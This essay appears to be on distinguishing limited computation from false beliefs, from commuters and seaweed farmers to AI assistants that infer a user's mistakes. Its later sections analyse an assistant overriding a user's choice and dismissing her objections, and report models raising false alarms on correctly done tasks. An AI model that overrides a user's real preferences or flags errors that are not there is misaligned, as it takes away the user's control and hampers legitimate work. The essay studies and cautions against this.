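The distinction matters for policy because limited computation and false beliefs can produce the same behavior, even under some interventions. Suppose one commuter knows that the fast road is clear and values a minute at one dollar, while another thinks it jams half the time and values a minute at two. If a city offers each a 5-dollar bonus for taking the fast road, both will take it on 82% of days. If an app instead halves the effort of comparing the roads, both will take it on 88% of days. The city therefore can't tell from these pilot programs which commuter would respond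 to a cheap leaflet about the true traffic. If the leaflet replaces the programs, the misinformed commuter will take the fast road on 88% of days, and the informed one will go back to 73%.

The effects also differ in how long they last. When the city shuts the app down, both commuters return to 73%, because the effort returns and the app, as described here, never corrected anyone's belief. The leaflet's effect should continue after the campaign ends, for as long as the commuter remembers what it said. Withdrawing a program may therefore separate the two accounts even when introducing it does not.

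### Changing the prize and the information together

An experiment that varies only the prize can fail to detect that limited effort lowers a person's accuracy. Suppose a person solves a problem 73% of the time when she understands it, and tripling the prize would raise this to 95%. If she doesn't understand it and guesses, the formula at the start of this section implies that she is right half the time whatever the prize, and an experimenter may conclude that effort doesn't matter. If he explains the method, her accuracy rises to 73%, and tripling the prize can then raise it to 95%.

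A better experiment would therefore have four groups, with a small or a large prize and with or without the explanation. If people do badly only because thinking takes time and effort, the large prize helps and the explanation adds little. If they do badly only because of a false belief or a wrong method, the explanation helps and the large prize adds little. If both are causes, the large prize helps much more in the groups that received the explanation. Lieder and colleagues and Enke and colleagues varied only the incentives, so their experiments can't show this last pattern.

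The design would still leave some ambiguity, because more effort can't overcome every limit. A person who can't hold five numbers in mind will fail whether the prize is one dollar or a thousand. An experimenter who sees no effect of the prize may mistake such a limit for a false belief, particularly if his explanation also reduces how much people have to remember. A separate memory test would help rule this out.

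Giving people information can fail as a test for the opposite reason. Reading a page about traffic takes effort, and a commuter who finds thinking effortful may ignore the page. If her choices don't change, the experimenter may conclude that she already knew the facts. To check, he can pay her to answer questions about the page afterward. If she answers correctly and still takes the slow road as often as before, a false belief about traffic is a poor explanation. If she can't answer, he can't tell from the test what she believed at the start.

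Learning makes the two explanations harder to separate because it can change beliefs and the effort of computation at once. Balci and colleagues' participants got better at seeing the moving dots during the same sessions in which they became less cautious, so their improvement could have had several sources. Testing people on a new task afterward helps somewhat. A commuter who has learned that one highway rarely jams should choose it more reliably from any starting point, but be no better at comparing two roads she has never driven. If practice has instead made comparing roads easier for her, she should improve on the unfamiliar roads too.

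## What if limited computation is what makes the beliefs false?

The experiments in the previous section change either a person's effort or her beliefs and check which one matters. But people form their beliefs with the same limited memory, attention and time that they use to make choices. If any of these runs short, a person can form a false belief and then act consistently with it, so that limited computation and false beliefs both explain her behavior.

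Suppose a woman bets on a fair coin. She doesn't know whether it is fair, so she estimates the chance of heads from the share of heads she remembers, and she remembers only the last two tosses. After two heads she is certain that the next toss will be heads, and after two tails she is certain of tails. If a ticket that pays one dollar for a correct call costs 75 cents, she buys one after every matching pair and loses 25 cents on it on average. (If she had started out thinking that every possible bias was equally likely, she would be only 75% sure after two heads, but her beliefs would swing in the same way.)

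Suppose a man has a perfect memory and unlimited time to think, but falsely believes that each toss of the coin copies one of the previous two, picked at random. He bets exactly as she does, so we can't tell from their bets which of them is forgetful and which has the false belief.

Other evidence can tell them apart. If we give both of them a written list of every toss, she will count the heads, find that about half the tosses were heads, and stop buying tickets. He already knew every toss, so the list changes nothing for him. If we instead convince both of them that the tosses don't affect each other, he will stop buying tickets and she will continue, because she already believed that. He also has to be stubborn to keep his model, since tails follows two heads half the time and he remembers every case. She can't notice this pattern because she never remembers three tosses at once.

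Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, work out when a biased way of updating beliefs gives the same results as applying Bayes' rule to a false model. For a belief about a yes-or-no question, the starting belief has to lie between the beliefs the person might end up with. Many known biases meet this condition, but no false model can reproduce the bias of someone who becomes surer that a coin favors heads whichever way it lands. Usually several false models fit the same way of updating, and the analyst can single one out by asking what the person expects to believe later. The forgetful bettor, if she doesn't know she forgets, expects to end up with a good estimate of the coin's bias. The misinformed bettor expects to end up certain, because in his model two matching tosses determine all the later ones.

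### A forgetful agent in a maze

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, build forgetting into a partially observable decision process. At each step the agent adds what it has just seen and done to its memory $\tilde h$. A forgetting rule $f_\theta$ then alters the whole record at random, and the agent applies Bayes' rule to what is left:

$$\tilde h_t \sim f_\theta(\tilde h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}), \qquad \tilde b_t(s) = p(s \mid \tilde h_t)$$

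It chooses by softmax according to the belief $\tilde b_t$. Because old memories can change, it has to work out a new belief from everything it still remembers instead of adjusting its last one.

They tested the model in a simulated maze. The agent starts in a hallway with a room at the bottom that contains an object, such as a ball. At the top, the hallway splits into two arms. The agent earns a reward for entering the arm with the matching object, and the reward is larger if it arrives sooner. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability $\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.4, a memory has a 36% chance of lasting two steps. With three such memories, the chance that at least one survives is 74%, so the agent benefits from looking repeatedly.

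The agents learned to do this. With perfect memory, the agent looked once and went straight to the correct arm. With $\theta$ at 0.4 it looked several times, and with $\theta$ at 0.7 it forgot the object on the way and went back to check. With no memory, it skipped the room and guessed.

These agents are resource-rational and also have false beliefs. The belief formula treats every surviving memory as accurate, but the researchers trained a separate policy for each value of $\theta$ with the forgetting in place, so the policy accounts for it. An agent that looks three times is using its poor memory well, but if it still forgets and takes the wrong arm, it is acting on a false belief.

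To infer $\theta$ from behavior, a program keeps a list of candidate values. For each candidate, it simulates many versions of what the agent may still remember, calculates how likely each version makes the agent's next action, and gives more weight to the candidates that predicted the action well. Zhu and colleagues tested this on agents with 11 values of $\theta$ from 0 to 1. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps, and after 100 steps the estimates were off by less than 0.01 on average. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the program at first could not distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because both lead to similar actions.

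Like the tests on simulated foragers, this test shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold, and the true value of $\theta$ was always on the program's list. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that both the agent and the program have a correct model of the maze, and that their forgetting rule is probably too simple for realistic agents. Forgetting is also the only systematic mistake the program can detect. If a person skipped the room because she wrongly thought the object in it was irrelevant, the program would probably report that she had no memory.

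They also trained an assistant that could remind simulated users of what they had seen or, for a larger penalty, tell them where to go. It rarely interrupted users with good memories and gave more reminders and directions to moderately forgetful ones. It relied more on directions for users who would forget a reminder immediately. The experimental test of giving people true information can therefore be misleading. True information corrects a forgetful user's false belief just as it would any other, but only until she forgets again.

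Knowing about a limit doesn't remove the errors it causes. *Memory Manipulation* (2026) models people who correct for the evidence they have probably forgotten when something makes certain memories easier to recall. Their average belief doesn't change, but they base the correction on how much they expect to forget, not on how much they actually forgot. Those who remember little therefore correct too much, and those who remember a lot correct too little.

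### Eighteen years of seaweed

Limited attention can keep a belief false for years. Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, studied seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who cut seaweed into pieces called pods and tie them to lines in shallow water. The farmers had 18 years of experience on average, and a crop takes only five or six weeks to grow. Of the 489 farmers surveyed, almost all could say how far apart they set their lines, but 86% could not say how big their pods were.

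The researchers ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. For 65 of them, they sorted the pods the farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each size separately. They estimated that the typical farmer would earn 7% more by always using the best of his own three sizes. For the other 52, they tried a wider range of sizes, and the estimated gain was 38%. These projections are probably somewhat too high, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. Farmers did much better on the distance between pods, which they paid attention to. For 80% of those tested, the usual 15 centimeters was better than the 20 the researchers tried.

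The farmers saw or helped with the planting, weighing and harvesting, so they had access to all the data, but they did not change their pod sizes afterward. The researchers then gave each farmer a table of his own results and talked him through it. Two months later, pods were about 7 grams larger than in a control group. The average at the start was 106 grams. The estimate is imprecise, partly because some farmers had learned that they should use smaller pods. But the difference between the effects before and after the summary is unlikely to be due to chance.

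In Hanna and colleagues' model, a farmer pays attention to something only if he expects it to be worth the effort. Suppose that using the right pod size would earn him 100 dollars more, and that watching pod size for a season takes effort he would pay 5 dollars to avoid. If he thinks there is a 4% chance that size matters, he expects to gain only 4 dollars by watching it. So he cuts his pods without looking, never notices the evidence in his own harvests that he is wrong, and loses 100 dollars to avoid 5 dollars' worth of effort. Standard rational inattention can't explain such a loss, because it assumes that people know what is worth attending to and so never lose more by ignoring something than the effort they save is worth.

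The example works best for a farmer who thinks only one season ahead. If he expected to plant 100 more crops, watching pod size once would be worthwhile unless he thought the chance that it mattered was below about one in 2,000. The explanation therefore works only if farmers are almost sure that pod size is irrelevant or don't look far ahead.

Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, assume that people are completely sure of their false models and ask which errors survive. In one example, a woman takes a useless cold medicine. She is sure that she recovers slowly without it but unsure how quickly she recovers with it, so she tracks her recovery only when she takes it. Her colds end quickly and she credits the medicine. If she had been unsure about both, she would have tracked both and learned that she recovers just as quickly without it.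 Their theory predicts that errors that make people ignore something relevant will generally last longer than errors that make them track something irrelevant.

Laboratory evidence also supports the idea that confidence keeps people from correcting their errors. In *Mental Models and Learning*, Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024) studied people who ignore base rates, as many of the Nairobi students did in the mammogram problem. They found that a wrong model of the problem makes people confident in their first answers, so they pay little attention to feedback. According to a 2020 draft of the paper, learning was still slow and partial after 200 rounds. But according to another draft, the error disappeared when the experimenters summarized the feedback, much as summaries helped the seaweed farmers.

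AI agents can get stuck in the same way. *Belief Memory* (2026) describes agents that save a single conclusion without the evidence or the remaining uncertainty. If an agent records that an online service failed, it becomes less likely to try the service again, so it can miss evidence that the service now works.

### Misjudging what more thought would bring

People can also have false beliefs about thinking itself. The resource-rational formula weighs the results of each way of deciding, $h$, against its cost. If a person has to estimate these for herself, she will choose

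$$\hat h = \arg\max_h \Big(\hat E\big[u(\text{result}) \mid h\big] - \hat C(h)\Big)$$

where the hats mark her own estimates. Her choice is the best one by her estimates, and she may still think far too little or too much.

Recall the person who decides by drawing mental samples, each of which is right 70% of the time. When acting takes as long as 50 samples, she earns the most by drawing seven. Here are four people who face this task and choose the number of samples that seems best to them:

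| Person | How often she thinks a sample is right | Effort per sample, in points | Samples she draws | How often she expects to be right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 70% | 0 | 7 | 87% |
| Overconfident | 90% | 0 | 3 | 97% |
| Self-doubting | 55% | 0 | 3 | 57% |
| Well informed, but finds thinking tiring | 70% | 0.02 | 3 | 78% |

The overconfident person stops early because she thinks she has the right answer, and the self-doubting person stops because she thinks more samples would hardly help. The tired person knows more samples would help but finds taking them too tiring. All three are right 78% of the time and earn about 3.5% fewer points than they could. As in the spider game, an analyst who assumed that all three knew the value of thinking would conclude that they find it tiring.

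There is some evidence that people misjudge what they will learn. Bohren and Hauser cite an experiment by Le Yaouanq and Schwardmann in which people drew the right conclusions from their past performance on a task but underestimated how much they would learn from it in the future.

If we can assume that a person has any estimates of how well different ways of deciding work, we can excuse any behavior, just as we can by assuming any computational costs. We can always say that she believes her way of deciding works and every other way is useless. We could even add that she had no time to form better estimates, and so call her mistake about thinking resource-rational too.

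The claim that people are resource-rational becomes testable again if researchers measure people's estimates separately. Asking each person in the table how often she expects to be right would distinguish the three who draw three samples. If they were told that a sample is right 70% of the time, the overconfident and the self-doubting person would draw seven, while the tired person would still draw three. If the self-doubting person believed this and still drew three, her doubts would not have been the reason she stopped early. But passing such a test would show only that people act consistently with their own estimates, not that they use their minds well.

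Hanna and colleagues' theory is testable for a similar reason. Farmers can have false beliefs about what matters, but the theory predicts lasting mistakes only about things they don't notice, and a survey can identify those. If the farmers had known their pod sizes exactly and still used the wrong ones year after year, the theory would have failed.

### Which differences remain?

It still matters whether limited computation affects what a person believes or how she uses her beliefs. A commuter who remembers only last week's jams has a false belief about the roads, which she would state if asked and bet money on. A commuter who is too tired to compare the roads may correctly say over dinner which one is faster and still take the slower one the next morning.

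It also matters whether the false belief lasts once the limit is gone. The forgetful bettor corrects her belief as soon as she has a notebook, but the seaweed farmer would keep his even if he had a few spare hours a week, because he would spend them on things he thinks are important.

This affects which remedy works. The bettor needs a record she can keep consulting, while the farmer may need only one clear summary, provided he understands why it is true. Even people who understand a lesson may not apply it to a new problem. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2023), in *Mental Models and Transfer Learning*, used feedback to teach people to raise their estimates after good news and lower them after bad news. When the experimenters changed the numbers in the problem, only half of those who had learned this still did it.

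In other cases, the two explanations differ only in how they describe the behavior. In Hanna and colleagues' model, the farmer would find the best pod size if attention took no effort or if he knew that pod size mattered. His mistake requires both the limit and the false belief, so there is no fact about which is the real cause. *Simple Models* (2022) studies people who can forecast only with simple theories, although the world may be more complicated. We can say that they have a false model or that they can't handle a better one. As long as nobody can relax the limit, both descriptions predict the same forecasts and mistakes.

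## How should an AI assistant decide which kind of mistake a user is making?

An AI assistant can respond to mistakes in much the same ways as the city with its leaflets and apps, but it deals with one person at a time and can sometimes act for her. Suppose our commuter owns a self-driving car, and its software detects that she often picks the slow road. The software should inform her if she is wrong about the traffic, choose for her if she is tired of comparing roads, and leave her alone if she likes the river.

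The assistant usually can't be sure which explanation $k$ is right. It can choose the action $a$ with the best average result, given what she has done so far, $D$:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_k P(k \mid D)\, U(a,k)$$

Suppose these are the gains and losses $U$ on one morning. Informing her always costs 1 point, because she has to read the figures.

| What the assistant does | She has a false belief | She finds thinking costly | She likes the river |
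|---|---|---|---|
| Informs her | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| Takes over the choice | 10 | 10 | −30 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the probabilities of the three explanations are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, informing her gains 4 points on average and taking over gains 2. If they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, informing her gains 1 point and taking over still gains 2. Taking over is better than doing nothing only if the probability that she likes the river is below 0.25.

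An assistant that knew for certain whether she likes the river could take over only when she doesn't, and would gain 8 points on average with either set of probabilities. Knowing for certain whether her belief is false would raise the average only from 4 to 5 with the first set, and not at all with the second. But the table covers a single morning, when taking over fixes both kinds of mistake. A fact she learns today can help her for years, and she may not want to hand over the choice every day.

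To estimate the probabilities, the assistant has to work backward from the user's choices. Researchers often describe this problem as an *assistance game*. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) defines a version in which a human and a robot take turns acting toward the human's goal, which only the human knows. The robot revises its beliefs about the goal after each of the human's actions. An assistant that allows for mistakes has to infer the user's goal, her beliefs about the world and her limits together, and her choices alone can't determine all three. Researchers have therefore built systems that take at least one of the three as given.

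### Working out what a user thinks the buttons do

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) studies people who steer a machine badly because they misunderstand how it responds. The method first records a user's actions on practice tasks with known goals. It then models her as choosing actions by softmax, based on her beliefs about how the machine responds, and searches for the beliefs that make her actions most probable.

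Several accounts of what a user believes the controls do usually fit her behavior equally well. If she has only ever steered toward one target, the assistant can explain everything she did by supposing that she thinks every button leads straight to it. Reddy and colleagues therefore use practice tasks with different targets, so that a single account of her beliefs has to explain all her attempts.

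She then starts a new task, and the program doesn't know its goal. When she presses a button $a^h$ in state $s$, the program works out where she expects to end up and carries out the action most likely to take her there:

$$a = \arg\min_{a'}\; D_{KL}\big(\hat p(s' \mid s, a^h)\;\|\;p(s' \mid s, a')\big)$$

Here $\hat p$ is how she thinks the machine works, $p$ is how it really works, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart their predictions are. If she presses "left" because she thinks it moves her up, the machine moves her up. Her false belief remains, but the machine behaves as if it were true. She still decides where to go, so this help is unlikely to override her preferences.

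Reddy and colleagues tested their assistance method on 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, and the order varied. With help, people landed much more often, crashed much less often, and performed 84 actions a minute instead of 18. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game did what they intended rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

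The help clearly worked, but the study is weaker evidence about why people had been crashing. According to the program, they played as if the game ran more slowly than it does. A person who thinks the game is slow would play this way, but so might someone who knows its speed and can't react fast enough. The help reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which would benefit both players. The program could not have identified slow reactions as the cause, because it considered only different settings of the game's physics. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know how a system works and still lack the computational resources to plan with that knowledge.

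The study also doesn't show that the program can tell one person's mistake from another's. The program helped each player using a model fitted to the players before her, and fitting a model to her own unassisted rounds then gave the same result. Players who had help agreed more strongly that they understood the game's physics (6.00 compared with 4.58), although the program was changing how the game responded to them. Someone who gets used to this help might play no better without it.

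Reddy and colleagues used the method to infer the goals of a simulated user who moved around a grid of 49 squares and had mixed up the four direction buttons. A standard method, which assumed that the user knew the buttons, inferred the wrong goals. Estimating beliefs and goals together did better than chance, but much worse than first learning the beliefs on tasks with known goals. The commuter's assistant could likewise first learn her beliefs about traffic from mornings when she is obviously in a hurry, such as on the way to the airport, and then try to infer from her ordinary mornings how much she likes the river.

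### Teaching people how to plan

A person who has the facts may still use them badly. In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022) built an automatic tutor for this problem and tested it on people. They used the spider game, with rewards of up to 4 points at the first step, 8 at the second and 48 at the third, and deducted 1 point for each click.

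A computer worked out the best way to plan in this web. The player should open the far places first and stop as soon as she finds one that holds 48 points. She should look at nearer places only if the best far places are tied. The tutor compared each of her clicks with the best one available at that moment. After a worse click, she had to wait, and the tutor highlighted the places she should have opened.

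Other players practiced without feedback or were told only which move would have been better. Everyone then played without help. Some played the same game, while players in a separate experiment played a harder one with five steps, a different story and clicks that cost three times as much. In the table, choosing a route at random scores 0 and planning perfectly scores 100.

| Feedback during practice | Score in the same game | Score in the harder game |
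|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 57.5 |
| On moves | 73.5 | 57.0 |
| On planning | 94.4 | 74.6 |

The benefit persisted when another group took the harder test a day after practicing. Feedback on moves probably failed because it shows a player which route was best but not how to find it. Those who received feedback on their planning started at the far end on 98% of test rounds, compared with about 65% for the others, and this difference fully accounted for their higher scores in the same game. Callaway and colleagues conclude that the tutor taught people a better method "without having to think harder". Evidently, most of them already had the mental capacity to plan well.

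However, the tutor doesn't diagnose the reasons for a player's choices. Its feedback treats the loss of 1 point as the only downside of a click for every player, so someone who finds planning unpleasant and sensibly stops early has to wait just like a player with a poor method. This hardly matters in a web with such large rewards at the end. A tutor for everyday planning, where less is at stake, could push people to think more than is worthwhile for them.

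In other proposals, the assistant supplies the thinking that the user is missing. Jacob and colleagues suggest giving a traveler who can't look far ahead a hint at the start of the maze. Zhu and colleagues' assistant gave forgetful users reminders or directions, but it always knew which goal they wanted to reach, so it never had to consider that a user might prefer the other arm of the maze.

### What a driver overlooks

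Limited attention can make a person act as if part of the world didn't exist. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, infer from a driver's path which objects she tends to ignore. In their model, she picks a set of objects $C$ to attend to and then drives in the way that would be best if nothing else were on the road. She picks the set with probability

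$$P(C) \;\propto\; \exp\Big\{V(\pi_C) - |C| + \sum_i \lambda_i\, n_i(C)\Big\}$$

$V(\pi_C)$ is the resulting plan's score on the real road, and $|C|$ is the number of objects she attends to, each taking 1 point of effort. $n_i(C)$ is the number of those objects of type $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is her tendency to notice that type, or to ignore it if $\lambda_i$ is negative. The model therefore combines limited attention with a false picture of the road.

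Suppose overlooking a patch of ice would lose a driver 5 points on average, and overlooking a parked car would lose her 100. If she has a habit of $-10$ for both, the odds that she notices the ice are $e^{5-1-10}$, or about 1 in 400. The exponent for the car is 89, so she practically always notices it. She would behave the same way with a habit of $+10$ for cars, so we can infer her habit for ice from her driving, but not her habit for cars. When Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on a small grid, they likewise recovered the habits for ice and traffic cones well, but the habit for parked cars poorly.

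Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether a preference could explain the same driving. They simulated a driver who tends to ignore ice, then gave a standard inverse reinforcement learning method the true rewards plus an adjustable bonus for driving on ice. The best fit was too erratic and mostly used one of two icy gaps, while the simulated driver used both about equally. So an assistant can sometimes rule out a simple preference from behavior alone. But they chose the scene to show this, and a flexible enough reward function could still have matched the path.

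In a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, and recovered each driver's habits from about 12 minutes of driving. The other cars followed paths that real vehicles had taken. The program was given the rewards, and each simulated driver chose what to attend to at the start and never looked again. The researchers leave tests on human drivers to future work.

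Even with human drivers, the method would not fully diagnose the mistake. One driver may not notice the ice, while another sees it and thinks it is harmless. Both drive over it, and the model would classify both as inattentive. A warning light would help the first driver, but the second would need an explanation of what ice does to tires.

### When the request contains the mistake

Users of language models usually say what they want, but the request may rest on a false belief. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who sees an error message about a missing package and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different environment. If the assistant does what he asks, he will get the same error.

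Ruan and colleagues annotated real conversations between programmers and coding assistants. They judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect, and found that the assistants recognized the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. In most of the others, the assistants followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. The 19.1% figure may understate how well the assistants did, because asking can be the right response when the user's aim is unclear. The annotators also attributed some of the incomplete or incorrect instructions to personal preferences, so not all of them came from false beliefs.

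The main part of *BASIS* is a test with 390 invented cases in programming, culture, education and personal preferences. A language model wrote the users' beliefs, requests and conversations, and another graded the answers and mostly agreed with human graders. The table shows average scores out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

| What the model had to work with | Identifying the user's belief | Solving the user's problem |
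|---|---|---|
| The request, with separate questions about the belief and the solution | 46 | 24 |
| The request, with an instruction to work out the user's beliefs and use them | 55 | 37 |
| The same, plus five turns of conversation | 66 | 60 |
| The same, plus ten turns of conversation | 69 | 68 |

Asking the model to think step by step, without mentioning the user's beliefs, brought the solution score to only 26. Considering the user's beliefs therefore helped more than extra reasoning alone, and five turns of conversation helped more than either. When Ruan and colleagues gave models a description of a different user's beliefs, solutions were worse on average than with no description, so a wrong diagnosis can be worse than none.

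Every user in the 390 cases has a false belief, so the test can't show whether an assistant also sees mistakes where there are none. *HelpMeOut* (2026) measures this in household tasks, after researchers inserted errors into some of them. Models that reasoned before answering raised their first alarm at the right moment in 42–50% of the tasks with errors, but they also raised alarms in 30–77% of the tasks done correctly. Most models that didn't reason rarely raised an alarm.

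A robot can reduce the harm from false alarms by not acting on every mistake it detects. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) stays silent about a false belief until the belief gets in the way of the person's task. If a man wrongly thinks there are apples on the table, the robot waits until he looks for one and can't find it, then brings him the apple from the refrigerator. By then his search has shown that he wants an apple, so the robot runs little risk of overriding his preference.

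### Informing first, then offering

The commuter's assistant can also learn from how she responds to its help. Suppose it shows her the traffic figures, and she switches to the fast road if and only if her belief was false. If she doesn't switch, she wasn't mistaken about the traffic, so a preference becomes more likely. With the first set of probabilities (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2), the chance that she likes the river doubles to 40%, and taking over would now lose 6 points on average.

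The assistant could instead offer to choose the road for her. Someone who is tired of comparing roads would accept, and someone who likes the river would decline. If answering loses her 1 point, informing her first and making the offer only if she doesn't switch gains 6.5 points on average with the first set of probabilities and 6.2 with the second, compared with 4 and 2 for the better single action in each case. This sequence also avoids the 30-point loss, because she can always decline.

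Asking her whether she likes the river would gain 7 points if her answer were always right. If one answer in ten were wrong, it would gain 5.6, since the assistant would sometimes take over from someone who does like the river. People may misreport a preference because they are in a hurry, want to please or have never thought about it.

According to *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026), a person's response to a proposal depends on what she can reliably evaluate at that moment, so an assistant should estimate this as well as her preferences. A tired commuter may refuse a plan for the whole week because she can't check it, and the assistant might wrongly conclude that she loves the river route. An offer such as "fast road today, four minutes quicker?" is easier to judge, so refusing it is better evidence of what she wants.

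Nobody has tested this sequence on real commuters, and its results depend on the invented payoffs. But offering help should still be better than taking over whenever overriding a real preference does much more harm than asking an unnecessary question.

### An assistant that can excuse any choice

The more kinds of mistakes an assistant considers, the more easily it can misread a person's preference as a mistake. Suppose it treats a false belief, the effort of thinking and a liking for the river as equally likely explanations for what she does. Taking over would then lose 3.3 points on average, so it lets her choose. Now suppose its designers add forgetfulness and inattention, which taking over would also fix, and give all five explanations equal probability. The probability that she likes the river falls from a third to a fifth, and taking over now gains 2 points on average, more than informing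 her does. The assistant would start overriding her although it has learned nothing new about her.

Watching her for longer wouldn't correct this if all five explanations predict the same choices, because the probabilities would stay where the designers put them. The designers could avoid this error by first deciding how likely a real preference is, then dividing the remaining probability among the mistakes. The decision would still depend on their opinion of how often people like slow roads.

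An assistant can also go wrong by acting on a diagnosis that is only slightly more likely than not. For example, Evans and colleagues' program assigned only a 59% probability to the woman who kept buying donuts really preferring the café. With the payoffs above, an assistant that kept her away from the donuts on that basis would lose 6.4 points on average.

The user's own objections are her best protection, but only if the assistant treats them as evidence. An assistant could explain away "I like this road" as an excuse for a habit, and a refusal of help as a sign that she is too tired to think. If it can explain away every objection, nothing she says can correct it. Its designers should therefore decide in advance which responses would count as proof of a preference, and have the assistant stop intervening once she gives one. This would sometimes leave a real mistake uncorrected, which in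 the example forgoes 10 points that morning, but overriding a real preference loses 30.
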